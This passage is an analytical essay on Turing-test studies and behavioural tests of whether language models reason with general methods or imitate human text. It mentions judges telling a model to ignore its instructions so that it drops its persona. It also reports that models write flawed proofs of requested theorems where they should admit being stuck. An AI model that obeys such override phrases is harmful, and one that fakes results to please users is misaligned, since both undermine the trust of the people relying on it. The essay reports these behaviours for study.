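Every language model received a short prompt to convince the judge that it was human, along with the game's instructions, recent news and some facts that participants would share. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also received instructions to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts and seven models. The table gives the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human.

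| System | Undergraduates | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges did no better than chance at telling LLaMa with the persona from a real person, and they picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human significantly more often than they picked the real person.

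Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen ran the test again with 205 online workers and a fixed 15 minutes per game. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. The median conversation now had 22 messages, about half of them from the judge, and the longer games did not make the language models easier to identify.

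These results are strong evidence that the models can imitate people in short chats, but much weaker evidence about general intelligence, because the scores don't seem to track it. GPT-4.5 had the same weights in both conditions, so it contained the same learned methods, but a paragraph about slang and introversion doubled its score. ELIZA, which mostly turns a person's words back into questions, scored about the same as GPT-4o, which could write essays and computer programs. ELIZA fooled 27% of the online workers, close to the 30% that corresponds to Turing's forecast.

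### What the judges asked

The judges asked few questions of the kind Turing had in mind. Jones and Bergen found small talk about daily life or personal details in 61% of the five-minute games, and questions about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences in 50%. Judges tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. When they explained their choices, they most often mentioned writing style, and many cited only a feeling.

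When judges picked a witness as human because it didn't know something, they tended to be right. Some mistook ELIZA for a human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic for an AI. Judges in a modern Turing test compare each witness with their idea of a computer, and people now expect computers to be knowledgeable and polite. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence. Bergen made the same point in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, saying the models won by making mistakes as people do.

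Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks cannot be the whole explanation, because the machine must seem more human than the human witness. That is a fair point against the view that the models succeed only through slang and typos. But GPT-4.5 was told to act like an introverted 19-year-old, while the human witnesses were not told to play a character. Jones and Bergen themselves wonder whether people would have done as well as GPT-4.5 with the same instructions.

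The judges who did best tried something unusual, such as typing nonsense or telling the witness to ignore its instructions, a common trick for making a language model drop its role. Jones and Bergen can't tell whether these tactics work because they take the model outside the kinds of conversation it was trained on, or because skilful judges use them. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen point out that the training data contain a great deal of writing about how it feels to be in love or to have the wind on your face. The same questions would have been good for exposing ELIZA as a machine in 1966, but developers have since trained models on people's written answers.

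### The test in Finnish

If the models depend on many human examples, they should be less likely to pass as human in a language with fewer of them. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested this in Finland with ChatGPT 5.2. Much less Finnish than English is available for training, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the formal written language. The researchers predicted that judges would identify the model.

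In their final verdicts on 36 games, the judges were right in 17, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. Colloquial language misled them most. In 23 rounds of questioning, a judge took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, and only 2 of those judgments were correct.

In the Finnish test, ChatGPT 5.2 wrote most of its own persona prompt, which also changes how to interpret the persona's role. Bergen had said that the earlier models could appear human but were less able to work out what that required. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to ChatGPT 5.2 and asked it to suggest a prompt. It produced instructions to write short, casual replies, forget details and avoid balanced arguments, and they added only a requirement to match the length of the human's answer. This is a small step beyond the earlier result, though by 2026 people had written a lot about how to recognize AI text,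 and the model may have drawn on that.

With only 36 games, the result is also compatible with judges who do better than chance, and the uncertainty in the published figures allows a true success rate of around two-thirds. The experiment included no weak program like ELIZA to test whether these judges could detect any program at all. And "less Finnish" is still a vast amount for any human reader. The result is slight evidence against the simplest form of the absorbed-work hypothesis, in which a model is fluent only where its examples are most plentiful, but not against a form in which patterns learned in one language help with another.

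Segersven and Henttonen think that philosophers such as Block underrate how much competence it takes to pass as a member of a community. They argue that a person ordinarily needs years of taking part in community life to pick up the unspoken knowledge involved. In an earlier Turing test among rock climbers, which they cite, a language model could reproduce the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. However, their argument depends on how people usually acquire this knowledge, and a language model acquired whatever it has by another route.

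### The broken inference

Benson-Tilsen's case in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* centres on this difference. His example is category theory, which Demski had also discussed with language models. If a person says certain sensible things about category theory, you can infer that she has something like an intuitive physics of the mathematical objects. She can recognize the same structure in a new setting. She can also add a property to an object or remove one, and have some sense of what would then be true of it.

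Benson-Tilsen says that inferring this underlying grasp from sentences is a "broken inference" for language models. It works for people because hardly anyone can memorize enough sentences about category theory to keep up a conversation without understanding it. A language model has trained on far more sentences than any person could read, so its ability to keep up the conversation doesn't guarantee that it understands the subject.

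He also argues that the inference fails where it does because developers optimize models for tasks that are quick, easy to score and well supplied with examples, such as explaining a standard theorem. Reshaping a half-formed mathematical idea over several months, which he regards as a key sign of real understanding, is not that kind of task. It is also harder to demonstrate in a chat, so people notice its absence less than they notice the fluent explanation.

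He considers Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from descriptions, about as impressive as a language model, but fewer people took it for a general intelligence. He thinks this is because we are used to intricate images coming from things without minds, such as a camera or frost on a window. Until recently, sensible new text about an unfamiliar question always came from a person, even if a search engine delivered it.

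Demski's experience supports part of this. In the dialogue with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, he compared the models to students who have memorized every textbook but never done the exercises. When he asked them to prove new theorems, they usually gave a plausible-looking proof with a basic logical error, which was often that the proof assumed its conclusion. Newer versions made errors that were harder to spot. A reader who judged the models' understanding by how much they sounded like mathematicians would have become more convinced with each version, whether or not the mathematics had improved.

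Demski suspected that training was to blame for the bad proofs. Developers reward a model for doing what the user asks, so it may argue for the requested theorem when it should say that it is stuck, even if it can recognize a valid step. He was describing the models of mid-2025 and had not tried the category theory conversation on a model trained to reason at length. His examples show that a language model can write good sentences without good understanding, but not how large that gap is in newer models.

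Sentences that would be strong evidence of understanding in a person are weaker evidence in a model. This doesn't mean that the model lacks understanding or that conversation is useless as evidence. A judge can describe a mathematical object that appears in no textbook and ask what follows if one of its properties changes, as Turing's examiner did with the sonnet. The answer is much more informative than a definition would be, for the same reason that altered test problems are more informative than the originals. Very few judges in the Turing tests asked such questions.

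### The missing update

Benson-Tilsen's second claim is that people should have learned two things when they saw a computer talk like a person. They raised their estimate of how generally intelligent computers had become, and he agrees that they should have. He thinks they should also have concluded that talking like a person takes less general intelligence than they had believed, and he calls this the "missing update".

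Something similar happened with chess. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program that could beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might tell you it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could not hold a conversation, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions. Most people concluded that chess requires less general intelligence than Hofstadter had thought.

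The size of the missing update matters a great deal, as some invented numbers show. Say that before seeing any fluent model you gave a 10% probability to a certain AI system containing the ideas needed for general intelligence. Say also that a system with the ideas would be fluent 90% of the time. Everything then depends on how often a system *without* the ideas would be fluent. If you thought this almost impossible and put it at 1%, the probability that the ideas are present becomes

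(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 91%.

If you now think that a system without the ideas would be fluent 60% of the time, the same calculation gives

(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 14%.

| Chance of fluency without the ideas | Probability that the ideas are present, given fluency |
|---|---|
| 1% | 91% |
| 5% | 67% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 60% | 14% |

Two people can therefore agree on the prior and agree that the model is fluent, but reach posteriors of 91% and 14%, because the first uses a likelihood ratio of 90 and the second uses 1.5.

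The 1% figure probably reflected a lack of imagination more than evidence. Before large language models, the obvious ways to converse without general intelligence were tricks like ELIZA's, which break down quickly, and a table like Block's, which cannot exist. Benson-Tilsen asked Demski to construct rival explanations for the models' behaviour and make them as plausible as he could. Each plausible rival raises the chance that a system could be fluent without the ideas needed for general intelligence. One rival is that a network has learned to recombine patterns from trillions of words, which almost nobody had in mind when they decided what fluency would prove.

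### Where the 60% comes from

The revised figure needs a reason, though. A skeptic would be arguing in a circle by saying that language models are fluent and lack the ideas, so fluency must be easy without them. Someone could use the same argument to dismiss any achievement.

Observing fluency justifies some of the missing update by itself. To see how much, suppose someone is unsure how hard fluency is. She thinks there is a 90% chance that it is hard, in which case a system without the ideas has a 1% chance of being fluent. She thinks there is a 10% chance that it is easy, in which case such a system has a 60% chance of being fluent. For simplicity, assume that how hard fluency is and whether the ideas are present are independent.

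In a hypothetical group of 10,000 systems that matches her beliefs, 1,000 contain the ideas, and 900 of those are fluent. The other 9,000 lack the ideas. Fluency is hard to achieve in 8,100 of these cases, and 81 of those systems are fluent anyway. It is easy in the remaining 900 cases, and 540 of those systems are fluent. In total, 1,521 systems are fluent, and 900 of them, or 59%, contain the ideas.

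Her confidence that fluency is easy has also risen, from 10% to 41%, because 630 of the 1,521 fluent systems belong to cases where it is easy (90 with the ideas and 540 without). So she has made both updates at once. The missing update has lowered her confidence that the ideas are present from 91% to 59%, but the model's fluency has still made her much more confident of this than she was at the start. To reach 14%, she would have to be *certain* that fluency is easy, and she needs other evidence for that.

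Some evidence of that kind exists. Chess is a precedent for people overestimating what a skill requires, though a single case is weak evidence about conversation. The training method is better evidence. Developers train the models directly to produce the text a person would have produced, using a huge number of examples, so one would expect fluency to arrive early whatever else is missing. This argument relies on facts about the training, not on a prior belief that the ideas are absent. It supports a figure well above 1%, but nobody has shown that it supports 60% in particular.

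Failures on unfamiliar problems are direct evidence that the ideas are absent, but they are easy to count twice. This happens when someone uses them to argue that fluency must be easy, then cites them again to lower the 14% further. It is better to estimate the chance of fluency without the ideas from how models are built and from systems whose workings researchers understand, and to count the failures separately.

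### Demski's reply

Demski agreed with something like the missing update. In the dialogue with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, he recalled that in 2016 he had privately given deep learning a 50% chance of being the right approach to general intelligence. If it was, he expected language-based systems to come first, with much more stored knowledge than ability to reason through something new. When such systems arrived, he was surprised and confused, and he concluded that his real confidence had been much lower than 50%. He had felt that conversation at this level would come with much more "actual understanding".

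Demski then offered another explanation for the surprise. Perhaps people were right that fluency belongs with all the other abilities, but the abilities are arriving one after another instead of together. Current systems would then be like early cars and aeroplanes, which were crude versions of machines that later worked very well. If so, people were wrong only about the timing, and there is no missing update to make. Demski did not claim to know that this is true, but it is the explanation behind the shorter of his two forecast scenarios.

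The aeroplane is a good example for him because the Wright brothers' first powered machine, for all its faults, already had wings that produced lift and a way for the pilot to control it. Engineers could improve it for decades without replacing those principles. A hot-air balloon had carried people into the air 120 years earlier. Improving the balloon would not have taught anyone how a wing works, though someone who watched it rise might have expected speed and steering to follow soon. Spectators in both cases saw people leave the ground, which was not enough to tell the two situations apart.

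On both readings, language models became fluent first and may gain other abilities later, but the readings differ on what that will take. If the other abilities are merely late, they should arrive as developers improve the systems in ordinary ways, and work aimed at one ability should sometimes produce another. For example, a model that gets better at applying category theory to new cases should also get better at applying unfamiliar ideas in biology or law. If fluency was just easier than people thought, each missing ability should need its own examples or scoring method, and should extend little beyond the material that developers provided.

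The date of an improvement therefore cannot decide between the two readings on its own. Suppose models start to apply category theory correctly to new cases. If a company has meanwhile bought 50,000 worked examples of mathematicians doing this, both readings predicted the improvement. If the models had no such training, and their new skill carries over to a branch of mathematics with almost no literature, Demski's reading gains a lot of support.

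His reading also needs a time limit, because without one any failure could be explained as "late." Benson-Tilsen's reading needs to specify an ability that he would not reclassify as easy once a model had it.

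## Behavioural tests for general methods and imitation

A tester can get stronger evidence than fluency by asking questions that different kinds of system would answer differently. To choose these questions well, she needs to know the ways a system might reach a right answer, and there are at least four.

An AI system may recall the answer to a question it has seen before. It may interpolate between examples, as someone who knows the rents of two-room and four-room flats can guess the rent of a three-room flat. It may have a patchwork of rules of thumb that each work in some cases and together cover nearly everything that normally comes up. Or it may have a general method, which works however unusual the case is. The absorbed-work hypothesis predicts mostly recall, interpolation and patchwork, while the other two hypotheses predict at least some general methods.

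People use all four. Most adults remember that 7 × 8 is 56 but have to work out 348 × 27. So evidence that a system recalls some answers doesn't show that it lacks a method. A tester looking for a method needs questions that can't be answered correctly any other way.

### Adding ten-digit numbers

Addition is a good example because everyone knows the general method. Allowing leading zeros, there are 10¹⁰ ten-digit numbers and 10²⁰ ordered pairs of them. A large language model's training text contains roughly 10¹³ or 10¹⁴ words and parts of words. Even if it contained 10¹⁴ different ten-digit sums, a random pair would have a one-in-a-million chance of being among them, so a model that reliably adds random pairs is not recalling the answers.

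Interpolation would also fail. The sum of 4,382,917,605 and 3,519,402,288 is 7,902,319,893. A system that interpolated between similar sums might guess about 7.9 billion, but it could not work out the last eight digits.

A patchwork is much harder to exclude. In the school method, you add the columns from right to left and carry 1 whenever a column reaches ten. Suppose a system instead treats each column separately, and adds 1 if the digits in the column to its right make ten or more. This rule fails only when the column to the right makes exactly nine and receives a carry. A better version looks one column further when it finds a nine, and a still better one looks two columns further. The table shows how often each version gets every digit right.

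| Columns the system checks | Random ten-digit sums | Sums in which a carry passes through three or more nines |
|---|---|---|
| One | 65% | 0% |
| Two | 96% | 0% |
| Three | 99.7% | 0% |
| As many as necessary (the general method) | 100% | 100% |

A hundred random sums would hardly distinguish the three-column patchwork from the general method. The patchwork has a 73% chance of getting them all right, so a perfect score has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4 in favour of the general method. A single well-chosen sum distinguishes them far better. In 1,234,567,891 + 8,765,432,109, the last column makes ten and every other column makes nine, so the carry passes through every column and the answer is 10,000,000,000, whereas the patchwork answers 9,999,990,000.

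Real systems also make slips, which complicates this. Imagine a system that uses the school method but slips on 4.5% of columns. It gets about 63% of random ten-digit sums right and 40% of random twenty-digit sums, while the one-column patchwork gets 65% and 40%. The fall in accuracy with length is too similar to distinguish the two systems on its own, although only the first has the general method.

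The pattern of errors distinguishes a general method that sometimes slips from a patchwork of rules. Slips can happen in any column and tend to move when the system tries again. The patchwork's errors always come just after a carry has passed through a nine, and they recur on every attempt. Another kind of patchwork, with a separate rule for each position in the number, fails suddenly at the first length not covered in training. Looking inside the network can show more directly how it adds, but a tester can learn a good deal from wrong answers alone.

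### Fresh questions

Most tests use questions without such a tidy structure, and nobody can count the possible cases. The usual worry with these tests is contamination: the test questions, or close variants of them, were in the model's training data.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the language models tested did worse on the 2025 exams of AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, than on the 2024 exams. Human contestants did better on the 2025 exams, which suggests that the 2025 questions were if anything easier. One explanation is that the 2024 questions and their solutions had been online for longer and had got into the models' training data. But two years of exams are a small sample, and questions that are easier for people need not be easier for a model.

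A tester can avoid the problem by generating new questions. *INTUIT* (Prunty, O'Flynn and colleagues) does this for everyday reasoning about objects and people. Experts wrote 24 story templates without help from a language model, and a program filled in names, places and objects to produce 5,760 stories. In one template, someone either puts a fragile ornament down gently or drops it, and the question is what happens next.

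Testing a model on stories written after it was trained rules out memorized answers, as testing it on random sums does, but the model could still be relying on a patchwork of rules of thumb. For example, "glass breaks if you drop it" appears throughout human writing and gives the right answer to questions about any number of new stories.

### Altered questions and altered rules

A tester can also take a familiar question and change something that shouldn't matter. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, turned a popular set of school word problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then generated many versions of each. Models of the time tended to score lower on the new versions than on the originals, and lower still when a problem included an irrelevant remark.

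Adding an irrelevant remark that contains a number is a good way to test whether a system solves word problems by the rule "use every number". This rule usually works, because schoolbook problems rarely contain a number that the pupil doesn't need. But if a system relies on it when asked, "A bus with 30 seats sets off with 14 passengers, and 6 more get on. How many passengers are on board?", it will use the 30 in its calculation.

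Changing a name in a problem is a cleaner test than changing the numbers. If the new numbers are larger, the arithmetic is harder, and even a system with the right method will make more mistakes. But a method for adding passengers doesn't use the driver's name, so if the answer depends on the name, something other than the method must be contributing.

Prunty and colleagues also made even more trivial changes to the spelling and layout of their stories. At the heaviest setting, extra spaces lowered the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o by about one percentage point, random capital letters by about five and misspellings by about six. These drops are real, but a system that depended entirely on the exact wording would have lost much more.

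*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) changed the rules of familiar tasks. One task was addition in base nine, which uses the ordinary column method except that you carry at nine instead of ten. In base nine, 45 + 36 is 82, because 5 and 6 make eleven, which is one nine and two left over. GPT-4 and other models of 2023 did better than chance on many of the altered tasks but clearly worse than on the ordinary versions.

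A model that fails at addition in base nine may still have a perfect general method for ordinary addition, with the number ten built into it, as many adults do. The base-nine test measures a broader ability to adapt a method to a slightly different task. That ability is closer to general intelligence, because a system that masters an unfamiliar domain mostly has to adapt what it already knows.

These results are old by 2026, and their scores shouldn't be taken as the scores of current systems, but later models have shown the same weakness. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey of the research, describes models that keep following a learned pattern after the context has changed. It also reports that models such as GPT-4o and o1-mini can solve many standard tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs, which GPT-3 largely failed, but are still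 unreliable when testers make simple changes. Those models date from 2024, so the survey provides little evidence about the systems that have replaced them.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known tests on longer problems come from *The Illusion of Thinking*, which Apple published in June 2025. Shojaee and colleagues chose four puzzles that they could make longer without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as needed and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping two rows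 of checkers and restacking blocks.

The models, which included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, had to write out every move. A program checked each move, and a single illegal move counted as failure. Each model made 25 attempts at each size.

The models did well on small puzzles, and those trained to reason at length stayed accurate on larger puzzles than those that weren't. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero, which happened at around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning.

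Within days, Lawsen (2025) blamed the experiment in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Lawsen credited Claude Opus, an AI model, with most of the writing. The Apple researchers had marked models wrong for failing to solve River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which have no solution. Lawsen also argued that the longer Hanoi solutions ran into the limit on how much a model can write. In one replication, a model had stopped partway and given the length of the answer as its reason. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the Hanoi puzzle with 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials.

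The objection that some puzzles were impossible was right. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues kept only the River Crossing puzzles with fewer than six pairs and dropped the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. But they pointed out that the models had mostly failed River Crossing with just three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

The objection about output limits explains much less. Lawsen's own estimate is about ten tokens (words or parts of words) per move, so the 255 moves for eight disks need about 2,550 tokens, and the models had 64,000. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggested that the models stop early because they misjudge how much room they have. But with eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50, which neither stopping early nor running out of room would explain.

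Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the explanation with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached. The model no longer had to write long answers, but it still failed at about eight disks.

On River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat once the impossible puzzles were left out. It also had little trouble with the two-seat boat, in which the earlier models had mostly failed to get three pairs across. It struggled with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat, which are among the most constrained puzzles that still have a solution.

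Crossing with 100 pairs takes nearly 200 moves, but the method is simple. With four seats in the boat, one pair can stay aboard and ferry the others over, one pair at a time. Everyone is always with their own agent, so no move is illegal. This method works for any number of pairs, and the model only has to keep count. The model's success does show that length alone doesn't explain why it failed at a Hanoi solution of about the same length.

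### Slips and collapses

The two sides also disagree about what a sudden collapse means. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) extended the Apple experiment to nine puzzles, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube, and to newer models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro. Accuracy still fell sharply past a certain puzzle size, often by more than 50%. The researchers had proposed beforehand that accuracy should decline gradually in a system with a real algorithm and collapse in one relying on rules of thumb.

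But their own formula for compounding errors undermines this test. If a system gets each move right with probability p, and slips are independent, it completes L moves without error with probability

pᴸ.

For a system that knows the right method for the Tower of Hanoi and slips on one move in a thousand, this gives:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
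| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

The method is as good at 12 disks as at five. The results look like a sudden collapse on a graph with the number of disks along the bottom, mostly because the number of moves roughly doubles with each added disk.

The formula can still predict how fast accuracy should fall if slips are the only problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. If that means 95% accuracy, a constant rate of slips per move would give about 66% with eight disks, but Shojaee and colleagues found almost no correct solutions at that size. For accuracy to fall to 1%, the model would have to slip about ten times as often per move with eight disks as with five.

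So a constant rate of slips can't fully explain the errors. A simple method solves the Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks. The solver moves the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, then makes the only legal move that doesn't involve it, and repeats. Each decision is as easy with 20 disks as with three, so choosing moves this way shouldn't become more error-prone. But the solver has to remember the position for longer, and growing difficulty in keeping track of it could account for the extra errors.

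*LEAD* (2026) describes an experimental design that separates these explanations. The model is given the best strategy and has to write both its next move and the resulting position. It has misapplied the strategy if the move is wrong for the position it wrote down, and lost track of the position if the move is right but the new position is wrong. Another condition tests whether the model can do each step without a long history, by showing it only the current position and asking for one move.

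Shojaee and colleagues tested another explanation, that the collapse came from randomness in how language models choose tokens. A model normally picks each token partly at random, so a long list of moves gives it many chances to pick badly. When they made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable token, it still collapsed at eight disks. With the normal randomness, it got 18% of eight-disk puzzles right. This rules out random token choice as the main cause, but not slips, because a model can consistently give its highest probability to a wrong move.

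The difference between puzzles is more informative than the collapse. The models could make 31 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but in River Crossing with three pairs they typically broke a rule by the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web. Lawsen attributes the difference to the Tower of Hanoi requiring hardly any decisions, while other puzzles require a search through alternatives. Both explanations could be true, and these puzzles can't distinguish them because the Tower of Hanoi is both easier per move and more famous. Testing an obscure puzzle with an equally easy rule would help distinguish them. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded with the two-seat boat, so the failure was not a permanent limit of this kind of model.

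Utsho and colleagues also report that when a model improved on one family of puzzles, the gain did not carry over to the others. This is evidence against the ideas-present hypothesis, because one would expect improvements to spread if the models had a general ability to plan and keep track of a position.

### Models from 2026 on a new task

Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, built a length test that avoids most of these problems. The test uses randomly generated logical rules, so it isn't a famous puzzle and the model can't have seen the answers. The researchers also checked by simulation that a solver that ignored part of the information would do badly.

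Each rule consists of many terms. A term uses three of 12 yes-or-no variables and is true if all three are "yes". Each term also has an on-off switch. The output is 1 if an odd number of the switched-on terms are true. The model receives a list of the terms already known and 32 input-output examples, and has to find the next term. There are 220 possibilities, so a random guess would be right about 0.5% of the time.

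To find it, the model must work out what the known terms contribute to each example, cancel that contribution and identify the three variables that explain what remains. Each known term adds a little more of the same work. With 255 known terms, about half of which are switched on in any example, the model must check roughly 4,000 terms without losing count. The researchers gave the problem to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with and without the ability to write and run code. The table shows the number of correct answers.

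| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol, no code | GPT-5.6 Sol, with code | Opus 4.8, no code | Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four of GPT-5.6 Sol's six failures with code and 255 terms came from overloaded servers.

The models' success with 15 terms rules out recall. It also rules out interpolation, because random rules that look alike can have completely different answers. The results with more terms are harder to interpret. Opus 4.8's results are about what we would expect from a sound method that makes slips at a constant rate. If such a method succeeds 3% of the time with 127 terms, it should succeed about 66% of the time with 15 terms and almost never with 255. GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect score with 15 terms fits this pattern less well,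 but ten attempts are too few to conclude much from this.

When the model could use code, the collapse almost disappeared. The model still had to understand the problem and write a program to solve it, and the interpreter only ran that program. Because the program works for any number of terms, it is a general method. This result is much better evidence of a general method than the model's scores without code.

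It is also evidence of a fairly ordinary skill. The instructions describe how the rule is built, so the model has to turn a clear description into a short program without having to discover the structure of the problem. Its training data contain a huge number of programs that people wrote this way. The result supports the claim that 2026 models can construct general methods for new problems of a familiar type, but it provides little evidence about problems where the hard part is working out what is going on.

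### Knowing a method and using it

Shojaee and colleagues had refused to let their models use code. They compared it to letting a student use software in an integration exam, when the teacher already knows the answers and wants to test the student's understanding. Their objection is reasonable for the Tower of Hanoi, because the program that solves it is in many textbooks. Lawsen's models may only have recalled the program when they wrote it, and a model can recall the text of a general method without being able to follow it.

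The Apple researchers found such a gap. When they put the full algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the instructions, so that the models only had to carry it out, the models still failed at about the same number of disks. The same thing happened when the researchers supplied a search procedure for the checkers puzzle. Koplow and colleagues found a starker example in two small models from Alibaba. The models wrote and ran a program that solved the problem with 31 known terms. The researchers then gave them the next step and left the program in view, but turned off the ability to run code. Accuracy fell to 0.4% or less, and three chances to revise the answer made no difference.

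In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models can use the ideas they can state, on a wider range of subjects. They asked models to define a concept, such as a rhyme scheme or a cognitive bias, and then to recognize examples of it, produce one or correct a faulty one. The models nearly always defined the concept well but often failed to use it.

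People who can define a rhyme scheme can usually write four lines that follow it, so an examiner can ask for just the definition. For language models, inferring the second ability from the first is another case of Benson-Tilsen's broken inference. The consistency test requires both the definition and the four lines, so it works even if the definition was in the training data.

The gap between explaining a method and applying it has different causes in different cases, though. A model that explains the Tower of Hanoi and goes wrong at move 45 might have lost track of where it was in the sequence. That wouldn't explain why a model defines a rhyme scheme and then breaks it within four lines, because the task doesn't require a long computation.

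### Competence and performance

In the 1960s, the linguist Noam Chomsky drew a distinction that applies here, between a speaker's competence (her knowledge of the language) and her performance (what she does with it on a particular occasion). She may know the grammar perfectly and still get lost in a long sentence because she is tired or has forgotten how it began.

A model can fail because of the test conditions. For example, a River Crossing puzzle with six pairs and a three-seat boat has no solution, so failing to solve it doesn't show that a model lacks ability. A model can also succeed by using a shortcut. In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans stopped tapping when the questioner unconsciously relaxed at the right number, and that he failed when the questioner did not know the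 answer.

Either side could use this distinction to explain away awkward results. To prevent that, researchers can name the condition or shortcut and then remove it. Pfungst removed the shortcut by using questioners who did not know the answers. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues removed the limit on output, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed, so the limit was not the main cause of its failure. Koplow and colleagues removed the long computation, and the failure disappeared.

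Help can remove an obstacle without supplying the idea a model is missing. A Python interpreter, for example, can run a program but can't determine what the program should do. The grid that made multiplication learnable for a tiny network, however, contained much of the insight. Before crediting a model for succeeding with help, a tester should ask whether a system without the idea would have succeeded with the same help.

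*INTUIT* includes checks of this kind. Each story has a control version that differs by a few words, and separate questions test whether the model understood the text and knows the relevant facts. GPT-4o scored 96% on comprehension but 59% on background knowledge, so some of its wrong answers may have come from missing facts rather than bad reasoning.

In the harder stories, the reader sometimes has to make two inferences, such as whether the ornament breaks and whether its owner will mind. GPT-4o scored at least as well overall on these stories as the 94 people who took the test, but most of its lead came from the control versions, which need neither inference and so don't test this ability. Using a statistical model, Prunty and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o scored about 82% on the controls and people scored 70%. When both inferences were necessary, the estimates were about 55% and 52%.

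The smaller reasoning model o3-mini did better than people when the story required only the main inference (about 72% to 61%), but much worse when it required only the secondary one (about 37% to 64%). Random guessing would score 25%. Slips would have lowered both scores, so this looks more like a patchwork that covers one kind of inference and not the other. Both models are from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones might well handle the secondary inference better.

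### Would people pass?

People also fail altered problems. In the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task, four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and they show A, K, 4 and 7. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The answer is A and 7, since an A with an odd number or a 7 with a vowel would break the rule. In most studies only about one person in ten gets this right. Another version has the same logic, but each card has a customer's drink on one side and age on the other, and the rule is that beer drinkers must be over the legal age. Most people then know at once that they should check the beer drinker and the young customer.

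Most people don't have a general method for this kind of logic, if a general method must work regardless of the subject. They have something closer to a rule of thumb for catching cheats. Song and colleagues report that language models have similar trouble with abstract or unfamiliar content, and that they share other human weaknesses, such as giving too much weight to the first number they see. Some of these weaknesses probably come from training on human writing.

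People also make more mistakes when problems are longer or altered. Hardly anyone could dictate the 255 moves for the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi flawlessly without looking at the pegs, and few would get through 4,000 logical checks in their head. The people who took the *INTUIT* test did worse when the stories contained distracting text, and their accuracy dropped by 18 percentage points when they had to make two inferences. If general intelligence required perfect answers to every altered or longer version of a problem, people would lack it too, so that standard must be wrong.

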